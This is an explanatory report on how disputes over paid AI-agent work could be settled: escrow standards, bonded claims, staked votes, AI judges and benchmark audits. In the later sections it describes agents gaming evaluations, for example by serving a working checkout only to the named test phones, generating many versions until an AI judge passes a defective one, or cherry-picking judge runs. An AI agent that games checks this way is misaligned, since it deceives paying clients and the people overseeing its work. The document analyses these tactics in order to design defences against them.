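# Dispute resolution for AI agents' work: bonded claims, escalation games, staked votes and AI judges

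## Agent jobs, escrow, and who decides whether the work is done

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. People and companies pay agents for individual jobs, and agents can pay other agents. When buyer and seller disagree, dispute resolution decides whether the seller did the job and who gets the money. People rely on courts, card networks and marketplaces for this. These systems suit agents poorly because, as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, agents have no legal standing of their own and cannot be sued. Designers have therefore turned to blockchains, and especially to the methods that prediction markets (markets where people bet on future events) use to establish who won an election or a match.

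Suppose a client's agent orders a web shop and puts $1,000 in escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until somebody decides the outcome. The order requires the shop to "work on mobile". The provider, the agent that takes the job, builds the shop and hands it over. The client tries it and reports that checkout fails on some phones. The provider replies that checkout worked on every phone it tried. Both statements can be true, so somebody still has to decide who gets the $1,000.

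### Delivery, process, conformity

A dispute over whether the work is done conflates three questions that need different evidence. The delivery question is whether the provider handed over anything. The process question is whether the provider worked as it claims, for example by using the advertised model or running the promised tests. The conformity question is whether the result satisfies the agreement.

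It is easy to check whether the work was delivered. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file changes. If the provider records the hash of the shop's code at handover, neither side can later swap the files undetected. One developer in the discussion thread of *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for agent jobs, reports attaching such hashes to every run of an agent in production. The developer observes that once the hashes match, any remaining dispute is about the quality of the work.

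Verifying how the work was done takes more machinery, but engineers know how to build it. *TessPay* (2026) describes a payment system in which the provider submits cryptographic receipts for its model calls and tool calls. Validators check the receipts, and the system combines them with attestations from protected hardware into a proof of execution. For the web shop, this proof could show that the provider ran its mobile test suite on Tuesday afternoon. Checkout can still fail on the client's phone, because the suite may not have covered that phone.

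Most of the trouble concerns conformity. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for agent economies, divides tasks into objective ones, which have an acceptance condition that a program can check, and subjective ones, which need judgement. Sorting a list is objective. "Work on mobile" could have been made objective with a list of phones and a test script. The next section discusses how far better acceptance criteria can make subjective tasks objective. They will not remove all disagreement, because *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that subjective tasks can produce it even under precise rubrics.

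Voters also can't look up the answer. In a prediction market on an election, they can check the official count or newspaper reports, but no official source records whether this shop works on mobile. The client and the provider know the most about it, and each has $1,000 at stake. An outsider would have to obtain the phones, reproduce the failure and then work out whether the fault lay in the shop's code, an old browser or the client's own payment account. Prediction markets therefore provide quite good evidence of how people behave when a wrong vote costs them money, but much weaker evidence of how accurately they would vote here, since voters in those markets can usually read the news.

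### What a smart contract can settle

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. Xu claims that a smart contract is the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system all at once. Xu's example is a computing task whose provider submits a cryptographic proof of completion, which the contract verifies before it pays. The claim holds when such a proof exists, but there is none for the web shop. A smart contract can compare numbers and check signatures, but it can't test the shop by trying to buy something on a phone.

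To establish whether the work is done, the contract depends on an oracle, a mechanism that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that ordinary smart contracts cannot evaluate the meaning of complex outputs, so the assessment of quality has to come from elsewhere. They suggest an AI judge, a language model that receives the work and the contract's terms and returns pass or fail. A person, a committee or a crowd of voters could also fill the role. In each case, the role of Xu's court is divided between the oracle, which reaches the verdict, and the contract, which enforces it.

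Oracles usually rely on money at risk to keep participants honest. A bond is money that someone posts with a claim or challenge and loses if the ruling goes the other way. A stake is money or tokens that a voter or juror locks up as security for honest judging. Slashing means taking some or all of a bond or stake as a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, propose requiring an agent to post a bond before it accepts high-consequence tasks. The bond would go to an insurance pool or the injured party if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. They use "bond" and "stake" interchangeably, but it helps to keep the terms separate because bonds apply to the people making or challenging claims and stakes to the people judging them.

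Finality is the point after which the mechanism can no longer change a verdict. Without it, the provider could never safely spend the $1,000. But a final verdict can still be wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that a payment executed on the blockchain cannot be changed, and that errors may surface long after a task counts as complete. If the verdict becomes final in October and the checkout first breaks in December, when a customer enters a discount code, the client has no remedy inside the system.

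### ERC-8183, state by state

Tracing every step of the simplest serious design, *ERC-8183*, shows most clearly where the decision about finished work is made. An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) is a proposal for a common interface between programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) proposed this one, subtitled "Agentic Commerce", in February 2026, and it was still a draft in late November. They wanted a minimal core that locks the money, takes in the submitted work and lets one party attest that the work is done. Critics in the draft's discussion thread replied, fairly, that this is plain escrow with nothing specific to agents.

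A job starts in the state **Open**. The client creates it with a description, an expiry time and the address of an evaluator, who decides whether the task is complete. The client can name the provider then or later. The draft allows either side to set the price, but in the reference code, a sample implementation supplied by Crapis and colleagues, only the provider can. While the job is Open, the client can cancel it by calling the `reject` function.

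When the client pays the agreed $1,000 into the contract, the job becomes **Funded**. The provider can then submit work, and the evaluator can reject the job even before seeing any work. The client can no longer do either in its role as client.

When the provider submits the work, the job moves to **Submitted**. The provider puts a 32-byte reference on the ledger, typically a hash, while the shop itself is stored elsewhere. Only the evaluator may then call complete or reject.

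The other three states are final. In **Completed**, the provider receives the escrow minus any fees. In **Rejected**, the escrow goes back to the client. **Expired** also refunds the client, and anyone may trigger that refund once a Funded or Submitted job has passed its expiry time. The draft allows no other transitions.

### One evaluator, no appeal

The evaluator is a single address and decides alone. In their security considerations, Crapis and colleagues write: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." Completion is also final, since no transition leads out of it. The evaluator can't split the money, so a provider whose web shop works on nine phones out of ten receives either the whole payment or none of it. One commenter in the thread asked for a path from Rejected back to Funded, because a provider may be one minor revision away from success, which could well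 be true of the web shop. Without that path, the parties must open a new job with a new escrow, and the client may not want to.

The evaluator may also be the client. Crapis and colleagues allow this for jobs with no third party to attest, and it may do no harm in small, repeated jobs between parties who want each other's business. But a client who is also the evaluator can reject the shop, recover $1,000 and keep a copy of any files it has received. Crapis and colleagues argue that a provider is safe once the escrow is full because the client cannot withdraw the money alone, but this does not hold when the client is the evaluator. The provider can see the evaluator's address before starting and decline the job, but an address does not reveal its owner, and a client can easily create a second one.

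If the evaluator does nothing until the job expires, the client gets a refund even though the provider submitted the work. Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified reference escrow on a local test chain. The task was to hash four documents, so there was no doubt about whether a submission was correct. The contract paid for eight of 16 correct submissions; in the other eight cases, the script had the evaluator reject the work or not respond. It also paid for all 12 incorrect submissions, each of which the evaluator approved. Because these cases were scripted, they don't measure how often evaluators misbehave, but they show that payment depends on what the evaluator does, even when the evaluator is wrong. When the researchers replaced the evaluator with a checking program that the provider could call, the contract paid for all 16 correct submissions and none of the incorrect ones. Such a program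 is easy to write for a hash, but nobody has one for a requirement like "work on mobile".

The reference code sets no deadline for approval, so after the expiry time an approval and a refund are both possible, and whichever transaction reaches the ledger first takes effect. The code accepts any expiry more than five minutes away. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, an operator's account of running a job market for agents, calls the choice of expiry underrated, because providers cannot do good work if it is too short and the client's money sits idle if it is too long. The provider of the web shop also has to check that enough time remains after delivery for an evaluator to try the phones.

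### What the evaluator gains and risks

Under the draft, evaluators post no bond or stake. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject jobs at will, and they recommend reputation records or staking for high-value jobs. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to corrupt the evaluation: a provider can bribe the evaluator, one party can run both the provider and the evaluator, or an attacker can flood the candidate pool with evaluator identities or insert a hostile evaluator when the job is assigned.

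Sun and colleagues put a price on the bribe. An evaluator without a bond risks only its future business, which for a newly created address is worth close to nothing. Suppose instead that the job needs *t* approvals, that each evaluator posts a bond *b*, and that a false approval costs an evaluator its bond with probability *q*. An attacker who stands to gain *g* from a wrongful payment finds bribery unprofitable if

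*b* > *g* / (*t* × *q*).

For the web shop, *g* is at most $1,000 and *t* is 1. If false approvals lead to a penalty half the time (*q* = 0.5), the evaluator's bond must exceed $2,000, twice the value of the job. But someone has to show that an approval was false before the bond can be taken, and Sun and colleagues note that subjective tasks may offer no evidence for that. As *q* approaches zero, the necessary bond grows without limit. The dispute arose for lack of an authority on whether the work was done, and the same lack weakens the penalty for a bad decision. Nearly every mechanism below has this problem.

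Fees can also reward the evaluator for approving bad work. The draft's text mentions only an optional platform fee, due on completion. The reference code adds an evaluator fee, which the contract pays when the evaluator calls complete and withholds when it calls reject. Suppose the fee is 2 percent, or $20, and a proper test on a dozen phones costs the evaluator $15. An evaluator who approves every shop without testing it makes $20 a job. One who tests every shop and rejects half earns an average of $10 a job in fees but spends $15 on testing, for a loss of $5. Reputation may offset some of this incentive if clients notice that work is being approved untested.

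One implementer argued in the thread on *ERC-8183* that charging a fee only on completion erodes the independence of the verdict, and backed a rival implementation that also charges on rejection. That project later moved to a fixed fee per evaluation because a percentage of a small job was too little. At its former rate of 0.5 percent, the evaluator earned about two cents on a $5 job, while transaction costs alone were one to five cents, before any cost of computing. The draft's reference code has not made these changes. It also lets an administrator raise the combined fees to as much as the entire payment, and because the contract reads the rate at completion, a change applies to jobs already under way.

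An evaluator who cannot tell whether the work is done has no good option. The same thread records a test job, on a network without real money, in which an automated evaluator gave the provider a score of 58, a grade of D and a confidence of "insufficient", and then approved the payment. The provider's wallet had no transaction history for it to assess. A later check declared the approval sound, but that check came from the project that had submitted the work. Some participants wondered whether the standard needed a third verdict, "cannot assess". The evaluator's operator argued that a verdict with an honest confidence label gives more information than an abstention, and that allowing abstentions would remove the pressure on evaluators to improve. The others came to agree. The argument is reasonable about information but weaker about money, because the contract ignores the label and pays in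 full. Under the bare standard, an evaluator who abstains by staying silent in effect rules for the client.

ERC-8183 lets evaluators give a reason for a verdict but does not require one, and Sun and colleagues point out that the ledger can show the same record of approval for good work and bad. The problem is not unique to ERC-8183. The researchers rated 12 systems and standards for agent commerce on whether acceptance rests on evidence that the work meets its requirements. None met this criterion outright, seven did so under additional assumptions, and five did not.

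### Who could sit in the evaluator's seat

In *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, an operator estimates that a competent programmer could write the contract in a weekend, but reports that the evaluator took months. The draft deliberately leaves the evaluator's design open. The evaluator can be another smart contract, which can run any procedure before it calls complete or reject, such as a vote, an appeal or a panel of models. Some developers already offer add-ons of this kind, including one in the *ERC-8183* thread with provider bonds and three reviewers. The procedure has to finish before the job expires, or the client gets the refund without a decision.

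Another commenter asked why payment shouldn't go through unless somebody objects, since challenges should be rare in a healthy market. Bonded claims are based on that idea. The table compares them with the other main candidates, each in its typical form.

| Mechanism | Who decides | What they stand to lose | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 with a plain evaluator | One address, which the client names at the start | Future business | Nobody |
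| Bonded claim | Nobody, if no challenge comes in time; otherwise a further procedure | The claimant's or the challenger's bond | Anyone who posts a bond within the challenge window |
| Rising bonds | The side whose last bond nobody tops; in the extreme, an arbitrator or a fork of the token | All bonds behind the losing answer | Anyone who can afford the next bond |
| Vote by token holders | Holders who stake tokens and vote | Part of the stake, for a vote against the outcome | Varies by system |
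| Drawn jury | Randomly drawn jurors, with odds in proportion to stake | Part of the stake, for a vote against the majority | A party who pays for a larger panel |
| Re-execution or proof | A program that repeats or checks the computation | The bond of whoever made the false claim | Anyone able to repeat the check in time |
| AI judge | One or more language models | Nothing, unless the operator posts a bond | Nobody, unless the contract provides a second instance |

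## What counts as completed: acceptance criteria, evidence and default rules

When the client and the provider wrote that the web shop should "work on mobile", they didn't say whether that includes tablets or a four-year-old phone, who has to show that checkout failed, or who gets the money if nobody can. Whoever decides the dispute has to settle these questions. The parties can agree on them more easily before the work starts, when neither knows which answer will favor it, than after delivery, when $1,000 depends on each answer.

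### Six terms to settle in advance

*RFC* (2026), a request for comments by a developer with the handle adpoe on a forum for Ethereum developers, lists what such an agreement needs. It calls the agreement a procedure manifest. The table applies the proposal's terms to the web shop.

| Term | What it fixes | A version for the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The conditions the work must meet | A test purchase succeeds on each of ten named phones |
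| Admissible evidence | Who may submit what, and from which sources | Screen recordings and server logs from either side, within three days of delivery |
| Judge | Who applies the criteria, and how | Three named language models with fixed prompts |
| Burden of proof | Which party has to establish its case | The provider must show that the purchase succeeds |
| Default rule | The outcome if the evidence settles nothing | Refund |
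| Remedy | How the money moves after each verdict | $100 for each phone on which the purchase succeeds |

Under this remedy, the payment for a shop that works on nine out of ten phones is $900, while a plain ERC-8183 escrow would pay either the full amount or nothing.

Parties can write some criteria so that a program can check them. *ADRP*, a draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone, 2026), provides for four types of check. The first looks for a pattern in a text, such as an order number on the confirmation page. The second tests whether data have the required structure, for example whether every product has a price. The third runs an agreed function, which could recompute the total of a shopping cart. The fourth lets the parties flag a criterion for human review when no program can check it, such as "looks professional".

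A dispute can also stall in several ways, and each needs an agreed outcome. If the client never responds, Stone's sample criteria release the payment after 72 hours. If the arbitrator misses the deadline, Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel, because otherwise an attacker could win the money by knocking the arbitrator offline. However, the table of deadlines in Stone's draft calls for a refund in that case, so an implementer has to choose. If the arbitrator reviews the evidence and finds it inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses.

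The burden of proof also affects how much evidence the parties keep and submit. If inconclusive evidence leads to a refund, a client whose phone recorded a successful checkout has no reason to submit the recording. If it leads to payment, the provider has no reason to keep server logs that might show failures. It therefore seems sensible for each party to bear the burden where it can produce the evidence, the provider for its own test runs and the client for what happened on its own phone.

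### Passing tests and being accepted

The best data on how closely written criteria match what people actually accept come from software, because many projects have both automated tests and maintainers, who decide whether to merge a change. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI agent reads a problem's description and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the agent has not seen. The tests come from a human programmer's original change.

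OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description, as in one problem that describes a single bug but is tested on three.

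The 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the full set. OpenAI looked only where a model had often failed, so the audit was good at finding correct work that the tests reject but poor at finding bad work that they accept. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. Investigator agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken; human engineers put the number at 249. In 9.4 percent of the tasks, the engineers most often blamed tests that let incomplete work through; the agents did so in 4.1 percent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

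Maintainers reject much of the AI-written code that passes automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing where they came from, and would have refused about half of those that passed the tests. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still 24 percentage points below the automated score.

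The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best. Current agents would probably do better. The 68 percent is more troubling for dispute resolution because it concerns the judges. If experts who know a project reject about a third of the work it once accepted, "a competent reviewer would accept it" is a poor criterion for a $1,000 payment.

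In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, asked maintainers to turn their standards into explicit criteria. A "blocker" is a criterion that a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it, and work that misses one scores zero. The other criteria add to the score according to their weight. Contracts could copy this division, with blockers deciding whether the provider gets paid and the other criteria adjusting the price. Lu and colleagues also use a language model to adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which deals with cases like `get_annotation`. They report a false-acceptance rate 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

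The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), draws on 55 percent more projects and has 43 percent more blocking criteria. The best model at its launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8. The scores are weighted, so 45.5 percent is not the share of the work that maintainers would merge. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had merged. Reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code had missed, so even a client's acceptance doesn't prove that the work was right.

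Cognition also grades agents on requirements that nobody stated but that a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the report mentions one place. That is reasonable in a benchmark but can start a dispute in a contract. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 printed every warning correctly but missed a blocker because it sent the second and third lines of a message by a different route from the first. The maintainer's objection is reasonable, since a later change to the warning function could break the message. But a provider who lost $1,000 over the blocker could answer that the order didn't mention this requirement. The acceptance criteria should therefore state whether the judge may enforce unwritten conventions.

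### Evidence of the process and evidence of the result

A judge needs evidence as well as clear criteria. Providers can supply a lot of cryptographic evidence, but most of it concerns how the work was done.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open for the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The holder of a key recorded these steps, and nobody has altered the record since | Whether the record was true, and whether these were the right steps |
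| Web-session proof | A particular website gave this response to this request | Whether the response was any use |
| Attested hardware | A particular program ran inside a protected part of a processor | Whether the program does what the client wants |
| Test report | The shop passed these tests | Everything the tests don't cover |

A web-session proof is stronger evidence than an ordinary screenshot, which a provider could easily fake. With TLSNotary, the tool that *TessPay* uses, a second party called a notary helps compute the encryption keys for a web session without seeing its contents. The provider can't forge the website's responses afterwards, and it can reveal parts of the session while keeping passwords and other sensitive data secret. *TessPay* uses these proofs as receipts for model and tool calls, and also collects one for the handover of the task to the agent.

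In *TessPay*, an "Agent Contract" specifies which proofs the provider must supply before the work starts. The paper's example is an order receipt from an online purchase, where evidence of the process is nearly evidence of the result. If the task was to order certain headphones for under $200, proof that the retailer confirmed that order at $180 is almost enough to establish that the task was completed. Process evidence is much less useful when the task is to build a web shop, because proof that the agent called a language model 400 times reveals little about the finished shop.

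The system requires more evidence as the price rises. Below $10 it relies mainly on a signed authorization. From $10 to $1,000 it requires a web-session proof for each transaction, and above $1,000 it also requires several notaries or attested hardware. The web shop is at the top of the middle tier. At a price of $5,000 the client would get stronger proof of how the provider worked, but no tier adds an independent check of the shop's quality.

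Stone builds the draft protocol around this gap, sorting disputes into two classes. Cryptographic disputes concern problems that a program can detect from the records: a broken chain of hashes, an expired authorization, an agent that exceeded its mandate, timestamps in an impossible order, or outside data that contradict the log. Code decides these, and the draft forbids sending them to arbitrators. Semantic disputes concern poor quality, ambiguous criteria, missed deadlines, and work that meets the criteria but doesn't serve its purpose. These go to arbitration, although a program can settle a missed deadline if the parties wrote the deadline down. If a client alleges a broken record but submits only complaints about the design, the system must reclassify or reject the claim.

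### Procedure Manifests and the missing average

The procedure manifest fixes the judging method as well as the criteria. The client and the provider agree on a rubric, the exact versions of the AI judges, the exact wording of their prompts, the number of runs and how to combine the results. Either party can run the judges privately before starting a dispute, so a provider who sees that the shop clearly fails can repair it instead of arguing. A program checks whether the manifest is complete, and the parties can't use the procedure if it isn't.

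In one of the draft's examples, a website contract has five requirements, weighted 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10, and a pass mark of 80. Three AI judges examine each requirement five times. In the first version, each run returned pass or fail and a confidence between 0 and 1. The majority of a judge's runs determined its verdict, and the majority of the judges decided the requirement. If the confidence was below 0.7, a default in the client's favor applied.

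A commenter with the handle chugarchugarr found a hole in this. Suppose that on the first requirement the second judge passes the website in all five runs and the third judge fails it in all five, each time with a confidence of 0.99. The first judge then decides. It returns three passes and two fails, with confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The manifest did not specify how to combine the five numbers into one:

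mean = (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 5 = 0.81

median = 0.69

A program that takes the mean computes 0.81, above the threshold, so the first judge's pass stands and the requirement passes by two judges to one. If the other four requirements also pass, the website scores 100 and the provider gets the money. A program that takes the median computes 0.69 and applies the default, so the requirement earns nothing, the score drops to 75, and the client gets a refund. The contract, the evidence and the judges' answers are the same both times. The commenter made up the confidences, so the example shows that the procedure was incomplete but not that such cases are common.

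The draft's author accepted the point, and in version 0.0.2, dated 14 September 2026, confidence no longer affects the money. A majority of each judge's runs must now give the same result, with no more than an agreed number dissenting, and all the judges must reach the same verdict. Otherwise the requirement is "unresolved" and is decided against whichever party bears the burden of proof. With the commenter's numbers, the third judge's fail leaves the requirement unresolved whichever formula is used. The client then gets a refund if the provider bears the burden of proof, and otherwise the provider gets paid.

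When the judges must be unanimous, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a shop meets all five requirements, and each of the three judges independently has a 95 percent chance of recognizing that any given requirement is met. All three pass a given requirement with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86 percent. There is then a chance of 1 − 0.86², or about 26 percent, that they fail to agree on a pass for at least one of the two 25-point requirements, and missing either one puts the score below 80. A provider who bears the burden would therefore lose the whole payment at least a quarter of the time, despite meeting every requirement. Real judges tend to err on the same cases, which would lower the figure. Still, adpoe is right to advise the parties to negotiate the burden of proof as carefully as the price.

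Another commenter asked what stops the person who runs the judges from running them 20 times and submitting the best five results. Suppose a judge passes a bad shop in 30 percent of runs. Five honest runs produce a majority of passes about 16 percent of the time, but 20 runs produce the three passes needed for that majority about 96 percent of the time. The remedy proposed for version 0.0.3 is to number the permitted runs before any results exist and accept one completed verdict for each number. Only technical failures, such as a lost connection, would justify a retry. As chugarchugarr pointed out, a company that hosts the model could still sign two outputs for the same number, so the company itself has to refuse a second run. If no host guarantees this, the proposal would exclude the model from judging.

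Other commenters reported that borderline verdicts can flip between identical runs and that companies retire models, so the manifest must also name a fallback. In the revised draft, the author claims only that a valid manifest is complete and executable, and says explicitly that this doesn't make it fair. If two parties agree on a bad rubric, the procedure will apply it exactly.

### Rules that change after the start

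Parties can write rules only for the cases they foresee. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the creator of a question can publish clarifications of its rules after trading has begun. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 of 185,550 questions (about 0.7 percent) and compared their timing with the timing of requests to the oracle. This produced 1,711 pairs of clarification and request, because a question can have several requests: a dispute over the first answer usually leads to a new request.

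| When the clarification came | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before the first proposed answer | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposed answer, before a dispute or the end of the challenge window | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposed answer | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the next proposed answer | 60 | 3.5% |
| After the oracle had settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

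Polymarket's newer software often creates the request when the market opens, long before anyone can know the answer, so most of the clarifications in the 83 percent came while people were still trading and nobody had proposed an outcome. They could still hurt a trader who had bought under the old wording. The 176 pairs in the next three rows are more worrying, because by then people were usually already arguing about the answer. The data show only the order of events, and Nechepurenko does not conclude that any clarification changed a settled result.

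Agents' jobs probably need clarification more often than 0.7 percent of the time. Many Polymarket questions repeat a standard form, such as who will win a given match, whereas a client may order a web shop only once. Jobs are also easier to amend because they have only two parties. Thousands of traders can't renegotiate a market's rules, so somebody must be able to clarify them without the traders' agreement. If a client decides after work starts that "mobile" includes tablets, both parties can sign a new version of the criteria with a higher price. Unless both sign, the old version should stand. Stone has a similar rule for arbitration terms, which a party can replace at any time, but not for transactions already under way.

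### Working to the rubric

Fixed criteria protect the provider from a client who changes its mind, but they also let the provider work out the least it must do to pass. If the contract names ten phones for testing, the provider could program the shop to recognize those ten and show them a simplified checkout, while every other phone gets the broken one. The shop would pass every test, but the client would lose most of its customers.

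In the discussion of *RFC*, the commenter chugarchugarr warned that a provider who knows the rubric, prompts and models in advance can tune its work to the judge without serving the purpose of the contract. AI agents can do this easily because they can produce many versions. If a judge wrongly passes a defective shop 5 percent of the time, and its errors on different versions are independent, a provider who tries 20 defective versions has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. A dishonest provider can run this search in the same private trials that help an honest provider find its mistakes.

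Hiding the tests makes this harder but brings back the problem with `get_annotation`, where good work fails for unstated reasons. Hidden tests can also leak. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible from their descriptions. For one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the software's release notes. A compromise is to publish the criteria and hide only the test cases. The contract could require the shop to work on any of 200 listed phones, ten of which the judge will test. It would also record a single hash of those ten phones and a long random number, which keeps the provider from guessing the phones. After delivery, the client reveals the ten phones and the number, and anyone can check them against the hash.

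Stone's draft also lets the client claim that the work meets the criteria but is unfit for its purpose, which would cover the shop that recognizes the test phones. But under the draft, a dispute resolves automatically when the work passes every programmed check, and it is unclear which rule takes precedence. If the unfitness claim does, an honest provider whose work has passed every check still can't be sure of being paid.

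The parties can also test their own criteria before they sign. Lu and colleagues had each task's writer act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with deliberately bad work. The writer then produced a valid solution that differed from the expected one, to see whether the criteria wrongly rejected it. This found both kinds of fault, but the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including setup. At $50 an hour that is over $2,000, twice the price of the web shop. The expense makes sense for a client who orders the same kind of shop a hundred times. For small jobs, Stone relies on a program that turns plain English into checks, and warns that disputes under $10 become uneconomic without one. The draft requires such a program but doesn't specify how it should work. Until one works well, most one-off jobs will have rough criteria, and the burden of proof will decide more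 of their disputes.

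## Bonded claims that stand unless challenged

Hiring a judge for every job is wasteful when both sides know that the web shop works. A bonded claim avoids this by making acceptance the default. The provider claims the job is done, posts a bond to back the claim, and gets paid unless somebody objects in time. Engineers call this design optimistic because the contract treats the claim as true until somebody challenges it. This reverses the default in a plain ERC-8183 escrow, where inaction favors the client.

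### From claim to verdict

Suppose the provider posts a $500 bond with the claim that a test purchase succeeds on all ten named phones. This opens a challenge window of, say, three days. If nobody objects, the contract pays out the $1,000 and returns the bond. The client or anyone else can object by posting a counter-bond, here also $500. The contract then holds all the money and refers the question to an adjudicator, which can be a vote, a jury or an AI judge. The winner gets its own bond back plus a share of the loser's, and the system's operator keeps the rest.

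The main deployed example is UMA's Optimistic Oracle, which Polymarket uses to settle its prediction markets. A request to the oracle states the question and its rules, the reward for answering, the size of the bond and the minimum length of the challenge window. A "proposer" posts an answer with a bond, and a "disputer" can challenge it by posting another bond. Each answer can be disputed only once, and the dispute goes to a vote by people who stake UMA's token. UMA's *FAQs* say that a disputer who wins receives half of the proposer's bond, and Polymarket says that a proposer who wins receives half of the disputer's. OpenZeppelin (2023), a firm that audits smart contracts, pointed out that in a related UMA contract the owner chooses what fraction of the loser's bond the protocol keeps.

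The winner does not receive the loser's whole bond, because otherwise a provider who expects to be caught could challenge its own claim from a second address and recover the full amount. If the operator keeps half, this trick costs the provider $250.

A sham challenge could still be worth $250 to a provider with a bad web shop. If the system allows only one challenge and the adjudicator relies on the parties' evidence, the provider can use a second address to file first, submit a blurry video and lose. The provider then wins the verdict and collects $1,000. The trick is less useful on UMA, where voters can look up facts such as the score of a match for themselves.

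On Polymarket, the bond is typically $750 and the window lasts two hours. Polymarket explains that the first dispute only starts a new round of proposals, and a second sends the market to the vote. The answer disputed first also goes to a vote, but OpenZeppelin (2026) notes that the result settles only that superseded round, and the market follows the latest one. This makes sense because many disputes are about answers proposed too early, such as a winner named five minutes before a game ends. A similar rule for agents' jobs could send the web shop back for repair after a first challenge, and to an adjudicator only after a second. This would add the revision step that ERC-8183 lacks.

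### How much checking a bond buys

Let *P* be the payment ($1,000), *k* the cost of doing the work honestly ($400) and *B* the provider's bond ($500). A provider who cheats hands over a worthless template that costs it nothing. Let *q* be the chance that somebody challenges such work. An honest provider earns *P* − *k*, or $600. A cheat earns *P* if nobody challenges and loses *B* if somebody does, so honest work pays better if

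*q*(*P* + *B*) > *k*.

With these numbers, *q* must exceed 400/1,500, or about 27 percent.

The checker has its own calculation. Checking costs *c* ($20), and a successful challenge earns a share *s* (half) of the bond, or $250. Checking therefore pays if the share of jobs on which the provider cheats exceeds

*c* / (*sB*) = 20/250 = 8 percent.

Providers can't all stay honest under these rules. If they did, the checker would spend $20 per check, find nothing, and stop checking. Cheating would then earn $1,000 instead of $600. If every provider cheated, checking would be very profitable, and cheating would become unprofitable. In the only equilibrium, the checker examines 27 percent of jobs and providers cheat on 8 percent. The checker misses 73 percent of the cheats, so clients pay in full for bad work on about 6 percent of all jobs. Averaged over all jobs, this costs them $59 per job.

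| Case | Jobs checked | Jobs cheated | Cheated and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 27% | 8% | 5.9% |
| Bond of $1,000 | 20% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Bond of $1,000, of which the challenger gets a quarter | 20% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Checking costs $100 | 27% | 40% | 29% |
| The client does the checking | 27% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

In the third case, the provider has twice as much to lose but cheats just as often, because the challenger's reward is still $250. The larger penalty only makes checks rarer, so slightly more bad work gets through. Raising the reward for catching cheating or making checks cheaper would reduce it.

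The last case is the most encouraging for agents' jobs. A client who finds that the shop is bad recovers the $1,000 payment and wins $250, while a stranger can gain only the bond. The client therefore has reason to check even when cheating is rare.

All this assumes a single checker who recognizes bad work whenever it looks, an adjudicator who is always right, and a provider who doesn't care about its reputation. With a second, competing checker, cheating has to rise slightly further, to 8.6 percent, before checking pays, because the two sometimes find the same cheat and only one can collect. If a single checker misses half of the bad work it checks, cheating has to reach 16 percent. Concern for reputation discourages cheating, and for an established provider it could matter more than the bond.

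### Operator's condition

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a version of this design for agents' tasks. A client publishes a task with its objective, its data and the permitted methods. An agent posts a bond, does the work and submits the result with evidence. If anyone challenges the result during the window, the network selects one or more bonded verifiers to rule on it. Anyone can then challenge the verifiers during another window, and this continues until a result or ruling goes unchallenged. This makes the sham challenge described above riskier, since an honest challenger can still attack the ruling it produces.

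Shi and Joo claim that correct work is the equilibrium of this system whenever

*B* > *F* / *e*,

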